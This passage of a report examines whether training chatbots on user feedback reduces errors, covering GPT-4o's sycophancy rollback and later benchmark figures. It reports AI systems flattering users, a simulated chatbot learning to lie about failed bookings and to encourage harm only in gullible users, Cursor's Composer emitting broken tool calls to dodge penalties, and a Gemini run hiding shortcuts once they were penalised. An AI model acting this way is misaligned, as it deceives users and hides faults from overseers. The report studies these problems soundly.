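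Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experienced employees who talk to each new model before release said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update despite its testers' doubts because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

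OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

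OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer one, from 2 May, gives an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

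OpenAI did not publish the weights or the results of the same training without the thumbs ratings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the change came from adding those ratings and how much from weakening the old signal. The case is strong evidence that tests based on approval can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused it.

OpenAI then changed its rules for releasing models. It had mostly used its tests for invented facts and deception to track progress, and a poor result did not directly block a release. The company now promised to treat these faults, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to employees' hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

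Results from OpenAI's next major model suggest that a developer can reduce sycophancy by measuring it directly and training against it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts likely to provoke sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the GPT-5 model that replaced it. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

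The results from real conversations are more convincing, because a model can do well on a fixed test set without improving elsewhere. However, OpenAI called them preliminary and gave only the relative change, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy remained. If the company used the same grader for training and measurement, the model may have learned to avoid whatever that grader labels as flattery.

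### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

Users might have liked the GPT-4o update for its tone, its memory or its flattery, and an A/B test of the whole update cannot separate their effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of agreement alone in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either defended that person or agreed with the forum. Reading a defence made participants feel more in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends, and they rated the defending replies as higher in quality. In messages to the other person in the dispute,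 50% of those who had read a defence apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

In the third experiment in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Compared with participants who talked to the critical version, those who talked to the agreeable one rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions, felt 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

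Naveed and Fain's experiment on policy discussions did not show whether people disliked disagreement or only how the chatbot expressed it. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and style separately. A warm, informal style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A provider would therefore probably not remove the harm just by making its chatbot sound less friendly.

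The live experiment may exaggerate people's taste for flattery, because it had no neutral version. The critical chatbot disapproved of participants' behaviour whatever they had done, and some participants may have been right to rate it poorly. This objection applies less to the imagined disputes, because other people had already judged them. Participants also only said whether they would return, and nobody checked whether they did.

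Disputes like these are also hard for an accuracy grader. If someone asks whether he was right to miss his brother's wedding, the answer "You did what was right for you" contains no fact to check. The grader may give the flattering and the honest answer the same score, in which case any positive weight on approval favours flattery. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

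Ratings from real conversations support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of them at Anthropic, used Clio to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

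Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, for each of the three kinds of risk, conversations where it was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the message was ready would not have reflected that later regret.

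These results do not prove that people reward harm, because Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm in a transcript and usually could not see what happened next. Some people may also have a lasting preference for letting someone else decide, and their ratings would reflect that accurately. Still, a provider that trained on all thumbs-up ratings would reinforce these conversations slightly more than ordinary ones.

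Replacing users with a scoring model may not solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with the greater potential for harm.

### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied what a model might learn if its developer kept training it on such ratings. The researchers used simulated users because the resulting chatbots could have harmed real people. In each round, a chatbot talked to the users, another language model produced the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the chatbot with KTO, using the best- and worst-rated conversations as good and bad examples. The updated chatbot began the next round.

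The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all the situations. Within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to earn good ratings. When a booking failed, for example, the simulated user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book.

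The most worrying result came from conversations about personal problems, such as the temptation to take drugs. The researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging what they wanted to do. Background descriptions suggested that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned this when the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible.

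A chatbot earns the highest reward by giving harmful advice only to gameable users, because each group then gets the answers it rates best. This pattern is hard to detect. If 2% of users are gameable, at most 2% of conversations would contain harmful advice, and a test without such users would find none. Two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language often showed little change after training, even when all users were gameable. With 2% gameable users, the scores were no different from the original model's.

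The study shows that a model can learn a harmful strategy through ordinary training if the ratings reward it, even when no one intends this. The researchers saw similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The experiment does not show how many real people reward harm, because the researchers decided in advance which simulated users would. They also describe one of their four settings, in which users have good experiences after following harmful advice, as unrealistic.

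### Longer conversations and return visits

A company that optimises for engagement needs users to keep talking or come back, whether or not they like any particular answer. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried this on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters.

Researchers trained a reward model on logged conversations to predict whether the user would reply to an answer. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model trained further on novels and other literature, wrote several possible replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself did not change. The researchers also tried labels such as whether the user had asked for a different answer or given it a high star rating.

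In A/B tests, this method increased the average length of a conversation by up to 70%. It also raised retention, the share of new users who came back, by more than 30% compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. The researchers tracked at least 10,000 new users per group for 30 days, so these results are much stronger evidence about behaviour than the stated intentions in the flattery experiments.

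The same training labels would work badly for a chatbot that answers questions. In their simplest form, they count the last answer in every conversation as a failure, because the user did not reply to it, and all earlier answers as successes. If a traveller asks when the last ferry leaves and reads "18:10, from the north pier", he may leave satisfied without replying, and the answer counts as a failure. "There are two evening boats. Shall I look up the times?" would count as a success because he has to reply to get the time.

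Irvine and colleagues built their chatbot to entertain users by playing a fictional character, so a long conversation may be what the user wants. Their experiment shows that a company can increase engagement this way, but they did not measure whether the longer conversations were truthful or good for users.

Return visits are a better measure for a chatbot that answers questions, since people can get a short answer, leave and come back the next day. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI used return visits as a metric. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, and described its goal as helping people explore ideas, make decisions and imagine possibilities.

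The two aims often coincide, because people tend to return to a useful product. But participants in the flattery experiments were also more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side. A company that compared two versions by return visits alone could therefore make the same mistake, a few weeks later, as one that used thumbs ratings.

Engagement signals do less damage when they are combined with a measure of correctness. GPT-5 includes a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer a question. OpenAI continuously trains the router on which answers people prefer, when they switch models by hand, and measured correctness. A switch is useful because it shows that the user wanted a different model for that question, though it does not show that the first model was wrong.

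### Avoiding the complaint but keeping the fault

The booking chatbot earned better ratings even though the bookings still failed. Cursor found similar behaviour in Composer, its programming model, while training it on real users' reactions.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. If it wrote an invalid tool call, Cursor's training system discarded the whole example. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

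An example with invented numbers shows why making broken calls worked. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer fails 70% of the time on a certain kind of task. The expected reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call scores 0, so it earns more than trying, even though it doesn't help the user. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they also score −1, trying has the higher expected reward.

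Composer's tendency to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions was harder to correct. Cursor could not simply penalise all questions, because some are needed when a programmer's request is ambiguous. A company that tracked complaints but not how often Composer edited code might have mistaken this tendency for progress, since Composer would introduce fewer bugs by writing less code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users also makes cheating easier to expose. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code soon notice when something is wrong, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. This is plausible for programmers, who can see that Composer has not made the edit they asked for. It is less convincing for the booking chatbot, whose users would discover the lie only at the airport, or for people who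 never learn that an answer was false.

Penalties can also hide a fault from the developer. In a small Google training run, a penalty on openly discussed shortcuts coincided with a rise in the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, from 11.2% to 36.4%. The figures come from Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which accompanied Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

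### Do the remedies work?

A provider could wait for the outcome before it rewards an answer, since a rating is more informative once the user has seen how the answer turned out. Cursor already measures whether Composer's edits stay in the code when it runs A/B tests. It expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

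Waiting for longer-term outcomes slows testing, though. Chai could usually compare conversation lengths within 12 hours, but needed 30 days to measure retention, and each user had to keep the same chatbot throughout. The delay also makes it harder to tell which answer caused the outcome. Some harm never becomes visible to the user. A man who doesn't apologise to his brother because a chatbot took his side may blame his brother when they stop speaking, and still give the chatbot a good rating a month later.

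Another option is to cap the weight on user signals. In the café example, any cap below 0.5 keeps the honest answer ahead. But the threshold varies by question, as these invented scores illustrate.

| Request | Honest answer's lead in accuracy | Flattering answer's lead in approval | Flattery wins if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the last ferry leave? | 1.00 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Will my café make money? | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
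| Is my poem any good? | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Was I right to miss the wedding? | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

A cap of 0.4 would protect the answers about the ferry and the café but not the other two. A cap low enough to protect the poem answer would leave little benefit from user feedback on any question. Meta's experiment with hearts suggests that even small weights have side effects, since its chatbot said goodbye more often at a weight of 0.1. A cap also does not prevent other changes from weakening the accuracy signal, which OpenAI believes is part of what happened to GPT-4o.

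A minimum standard may work better than a cap. The developer could count approval only for answers that score at least 0.7 for accuracy. The flattering answer about the café would then get 0.6 in total however much users liked it, and the honest one would always score higher. Approval could still help the model choose between two accurate answers, for instance by favouring the clearer one. The minimum doesn't help with the wedding, where the grader scores the answers as equally accurate.

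Such questions need a separate check for the fault itself, like the sycophancy score OpenAI used for GPT-5. That score is the only one of these remedies for which OpenAI has published before-and-after figures. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, so a grader could also look for those omissions.

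In the 2024 experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful advice in conversations about personal problems. But they did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

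The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a more detailed set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict limit. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to flag. A stronger judge would probably catch more of this, but any harmful behaviour it missed would still get good ratings, so training would continue to push the model towards it.

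The last safeguard is a veto before launch. OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem with GPT-4o, and under the new rules their doubts could have stopped the update. But the rules leave the decision to the company, which may find it hard to let a few employees' unease block a model that users like. Vetoes based on impressions will also sometimes delay good models.

Hands-on testing also takes time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so its employees could talk to each one at length. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. It first runs automatic tests and holds back versions that do significantly worse, but these tests can catch only the faults they measure. A company that updates its model this often could still have people examine a sample of versions and compare each with one from several weeks earlier, to make a slow drift towards flattery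 noticeable.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will fix sycophancy voluntarily, because it attracts users. They suggest that regulators could require an audit of a model's behaviour before release. This would take the release decision away from the people who benefit from high engagement. But an auditor who used only standard questions could miss harm directed at a small group of users. To find it, the auditor would need conversations like those the model learned from, and usually only the provider has them.

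## Whether the errors become fewer

Outsiders who want to know whether user feedback makes a company's chatbot more accurate have to rely largely on the company's own figures. OpenAI has published the most relevant ones. In 2026 it tested a series of new models on its user-flagged set.

### Six models on the user-flagged set

OpenAI calls ChatGPT's fast default models "Instant". In March, GPT-5.3 Instant made 22.5% fewer factual errors on the set than earlier models when it could search the web and 9.6% fewer when it could not, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). The larger gain with web access suggests the model had improved more at using search results than at recalling facts. In May, its successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

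The slower models, which reason before they answer, improved less evenly. When GPT-5.4 came out in March, OpenAI announced that its individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and that its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's responses contained an error only 3% less often than GPT-5.4's. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, but it was significantly less likely to repeat errors that users had reported. In September, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and repeated fewer of the reported ones. OpenAI found the largest gains when Astra had very little time to reason.

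The April result looks odd because OpenAI also said that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct. Taken literally, this would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were correct, since GPT-5.5 can't be correct more than 100% of the time. OpenAI may have meant that the claims were 23% less likely to be false. It attributes the gap between the two results to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

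Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the old model's claims are false and each answer contains ten claims. If the errors are independent, 40% of answers contain at least one. The new model cuts the share of false claims by 23%, to 3.85%, but makes 12 or 13 claims per answer, so about 39% of its answers contain an error. Someone who reads a whole answer is then almost as likely as before to see a false claim, although they also get more correct information.

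### The selection effect

Since a test built from complaints can favour new models, these comparisons may exaggerate progress. The fewer errors the models share, the greater the exaggeration. Suppose an old and a new model answer the same 1,000 prompts, and each gets 100 wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. If users report all the old model's errors, those 100 prompts become the test set. The new model fails 40 of them, so errors seem to have fallen by 60%, although both models are wrong equally often. The test leaves out the 60 prompts that only the new model gets wrong.

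The result depends on whose errors the users reported. In this table, both models still get 100 of the 1,000 prompts wrong.

| Source of the 100 reported errors | Old model fails | New model fails | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old model | 100 | 40 | 60% fewer errors |
| Half the old model, half a still older one | 70 | 40 | 43% fewer |
| A still older model that resembles the old one more | 50 | 40 | 20% fewer |
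| A still older model that resembles both equally | 40 | 40 | None |
| The new model | 40 | 100 | 150% more |

The effect is therefore weaker when the reports come from a model that predates both models being compared, and it disappears if those two repeat equally many of its errors. It is also weaker when models vary their answers. If the old model correctly answered 30 of the 100 prompts it had failed when given them again, the apparent improvement would shrink from 60% to 43%. OpenAI says the reports came from users of its "prior models", so it is unclear how many concerned the model it used for comparison.

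Counting only repeated errors can exaggerate progress even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated errors fell much more than its errors overall, so it must often have replaced one error with another.

Selection is unlikely to explain all of the progress, though. OpenAI also tests its models on difficult medical, legal and financial questions that don't come from users' complaints. GPT-5.3 Instant's errors on these fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it, and GPT-5.5 Instant then made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. If selection were the main cause, the gains should have been larger on the user-flagged set, but they were smaller in all three comparisons. OpenAI may have put more work into medicine, law and finance, which would also produce this pattern. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports significant improvements on a third set, which represents ordinary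 ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts.

### Feedback is one change among many

Even a fair test of two models would not show how much user feedback had contributed. OpenAI changes many things between releases, and credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. A model may also make fewer errors because it searches the web more often or spends longer reasoning.

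OpenAI directly credits user feedback for some of the changes to tone, relevance and conversational flow in GPT-5.3 Instant. Users had complained that the previous version refused harmless questions and sounded "preachy". The company doesn't attribute the fall in factual errors to these complaints. To measure how much they contributed, it would have to train the same model twice, once with the complaints and once with an equal amount of other data, and test both versions on new questions. None of the six releases came with such a comparison.

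Other kinds of bad answers can also become more common as factual errors fall. GPT-5.5 Instant made far fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant, but on difficult prompts that invited gory content, it stayed within OpenAI's rules only 70.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant. For prohibited sexual content, the share fell from 85.7% to 80.6%. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional filters that protect users, so some of the harmful answers would not have reached them.

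The user-flagged results are easy to confuse with a more prominent figure for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true. The announcement also says Astra is three times less likely to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores. The benchmark therefore probably measures whether a model claims abilities it lacks, such as access to a tool, and is weak evidence of whether it gets facts such as ferry times right.

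The figure also changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's score dropped from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, before both returned to their original values. Astra's advantage over Sol went from 66% to 79% and back within about a day. OpenAI told her that most tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the version and settings, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told her that OpenAI's technical documentation contains "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't judge whether a change of two percentage points could be due to chance.

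### Error rates in ordinary use

OpenAI has also measured errors without starting from complaints. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared two new models with the ones they replaced on production traffic, with web browsing switched on. The faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking replaced o3. These are the results that OpenAI published in a chart:

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
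|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The share of answers with a major false claim fell by 44% for the faster model, gpt-5-main, and by 78% for the slower one. This is better evidence of progress than the user-flagged results, because these conversations weren't chosen for an earlier model's mistakes. Part of gpt-5-main's gain came from making fewer claims. Based on the chart's averages, GPT-4o made roughly 1.0 false claims per answer and gpt-5-main 0.6. If gpt-5-main had made as many claims as GPT-4o at its own error rate, about 0.75 would have been false, so greater accuracy accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The slower model's gain is harder to attribute to making fewer claims, because it made nearly as many correct claims as o3.

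Later results aren't directly comparable with this series. The news site Aigazine, reporting on OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2, gives the share of answers with a major error as 7.3% for GPT-5's thinking model, 8.8% for GPT-5.1's and 5.8% for GPT-5.2's. At launch, OpenAI had reported 4.8% for GPT-5's thinking model. The same model's share of false claims fell from 4.5% at launch to 1.1% in the later test. The model is unlikely to have become both better and worse, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or both. Within the later test, GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5, so a new version can also be worse than the one before it.

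Measured error rates can even move in opposite directions on ordinary and user-flagged conversations. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for invented facts on representative ChatGPT prompts. For both models, the rate of invented facts appeared to rise, while errors on the user-flagged set fell. OpenAI doubts the GPT-5.5 result because removing personal details from the conversations may have made correct answers look invented. It considers the GPT-5.6 Sol result a minor concern because such inventions are very rare and the LLM judge often flags them wrongly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also forecast a 10% drop in answers that conceal uncertainty and a drop of about 30% in false reports of completed work. These categories cover deception, not ordinary mistakes, so the two kinds of test don't contradict each other.

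Tests on health questions allow another comparison that does not depend on complaints. On HealthBench, a public test of health answers, GPT-5 scored 57.7 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra 58.3, after an adjustment that removes the advantage of long answers. On a version for clinicians' questions, scores rose from 46.2 to 64.7 over the same 13 months. OpenAI believes that the general test is too close to its ceiling to show further progress. Both tests also give credit for completeness, so the scores aren't error rates, but the apparent pace of improvement depends heavily on which test is used.

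### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many providers on factual questions, calculates how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining when it fails to give the right answer. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 86%. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, so out of 100 questions it would get 57 right, guess wrongly on about 37 and decline about six. As the newsletter writer karozieminski points out, the 86% is therefore not the share of all its answers that were wrong. The Decoder called hallucinations the model's weak spot despite its record accuracy.

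*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, running at maximum effort in November, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. If it had correctly answered the same 57 questions as GPT-5.5, it would have answered about 25 wrongly and declined to guess on 18. This is a clear improvement, and none of these questions came from complaints about OpenAI's models.

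The remaining guesses are the kind of error users are least able to report. Tests that deduct points for errors, which Kalai and colleagues discuss, would discourage such guesses without any user feedback. Some models already guess far less. In October, Artificial Analysis measured a guessing rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate is useful only if the model also answers many questions correctly, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

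### AI Overviews after two years of corrections

Google has had a lot of feedback on AI Overviews since May 2024, including public ridicule, thumbs ratings and data on which summaries people ignore. In *Google Search* (2026), the American child-safety organisation Common Sense Media tested Overviews and AI Mode for remaining errors. From 19 May to 1 July 2026, its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches and conversations from accounts they had registered to children aged 11 and 15.

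| Type of question | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office: correct | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| News from the previous few days: fully correct | About 75% | About 75% |
| Questions about something that never happened: false premise rejected | About 50% | About 80% |

The wrong answers to the last type of question were detailed. When asked about the "final outcome" of an American government case against TikTok that was still in court, an Overview reported a $400 million settlement. When asked which provisions an online safety bill had contained when it became law, another listed them, although nobody had signed the bill. Google's repairs in 2024 targeted absurd questions, such as how many rocks to eat. The questions in this test sounded plausible, so a wrong answer would look plausible too and would probably not attract mockery.

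Some faults resemble those Google had already tried to fix. Google restricted the use of posts by ordinary users, but two years later, 29% of the more than 2,100 sources the researchers checked were Facebook posts, Reddit threads, YouTube clips and similar material. When a tester asked about smoking cannabis every morning after waking up, the Overview repeated Reddit users' advice on strains and doses.

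Both features also sometimes directed people with eating disorders to a helpline that had closed in 2023, before Google introduced Overviews to all Americans. Google could have found this error by calling the number. Users are unlikely to report it reliably, because someone in distress who reaches a dead line may not go back to the search page and press thumbs-down. A click on the number would have looked like a sign that the answer was useful.

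After seeing a draft, Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the tested prompts, but the researchers did not verify this. Such changes are hard to check with a single search, because 43% of history queries produced materially different answers when the researchers repeated them.

The study can't show whether Overviews have become more accurate, because the researchers did not ask the same questions in 2024. They also split only 280 prompts on recent events, known answers and false premises between the two features, so each percentage is based on a small sample. And they chose many of the questions because they expected them to produce errors. The results do show that serious errors remained after two years of feedback. AI Mode rejected false premises much more often than Overviews did, which suggests that Google could already do better.

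### Closer tests of feedback

A few projects compared a system before and after its developers trained it on feedback. In 2022, Meta released a public chatbot called BlenderBot 3 and collected conversations and ratings from users who agreed to share them. It then trained an updated version, BlenderBot 3x, on this material. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that evaluators judged 94.4% of the new version's responses good, compared with 85.3% for the old one, so the share that fell short dropped from 14.7% to 5.6%. The new version also responded more safely in difficult conversations.

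This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback than any of OpenAI's, because the purpose of the update was to learn from users. But the researchers also developed methods for ignoring trolls, so the result applies to carefully filtered feedback. Evaluators also judged whether a response seemed good in conversation. Someone who doesn't look up a ferry time may approve of a false one, so the share of false statements could have fallen by much less. BlenderBot 3 was also much weaker than today's chatbots, so it had more obvious faults to correct.

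Airbnb collected feedback from people better able to recognise errors: its customer-support employees, who use a language model that retrieves help articles and drafts replies. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes how these employees compared pairs of drafts, recorded whether they used a draft and why, marked which articles were relevant, and noted missing information. Airbnb used their judgements to update the system within weeks instead of months.

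In a trial with support employees in the United States, the system's recall rose by 11.7%, so it found more of the relevant articles among the first 75 it retrieved. Precision among the first eight rose by 14.8%. The drafts' helpfulness increased by 8.4%, and employees used them 4.5% more often. Recall and precision are closer to measures of accuracy than helpfulness and use, which are closer to preference. Finding the right article makes a correct reply more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Employees judged drafts as part of their job and could see the customer's case, so their feedback was probably much more reliable than thumbs ratings from the public.

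Neither project shows that training on complaints works better than training on the same amount of other data, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does.

The table compares these results with those of earlier experiments with Alexa, Cursor's Tab model and users' objections. The last column rates how well each result supports the claim that feedback reduced the number of errors.

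| Study | Measure | Outcome | Strength of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's user-flagged set, 2026 | Factual accuracy | Fewer errors in each of six releases | Weak: selection effect and many simultaneous changes |
| Production traffic at the GPT-5 launch (OpenAI) | Factual accuracy | 44% and 78% fewer answers with a major false claim | Good evidence that errors fell, none that feedback was the cause |
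| Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Wrong guesses among questions not answered correctly | 86% for the older model, 59% for the newer | Good evidence of less guessing, none on feedback |
| AI Overviews (Common Sense Media) | Factual accuracy | 85–90% correct on known answers, about 50% of false premises rejected | None: no earlier measurement |
| BlenderBot 3x | Evaluators' judgement and safety | Good responses up from 85.3% to 94.4% | Moderate for quality, weak for accuracy |
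| Airbnb | Retrieval, helpfulness and use | Gains of 4.5% to 14.8% | Moderate, for feedback from trained employees |
| Alexa's rewritten requests | Failed requests | More than 30% fewer in an A/B test | Strong, for failures that users notice at once |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted suggestions | Acceptance rate up 28% | Moderate for acceptance, none for accuracy |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Problems resolved in a revised answer | 89% with the user's objection and 70% without it for a large model | Moderate for repairing that answer, none for later ones |
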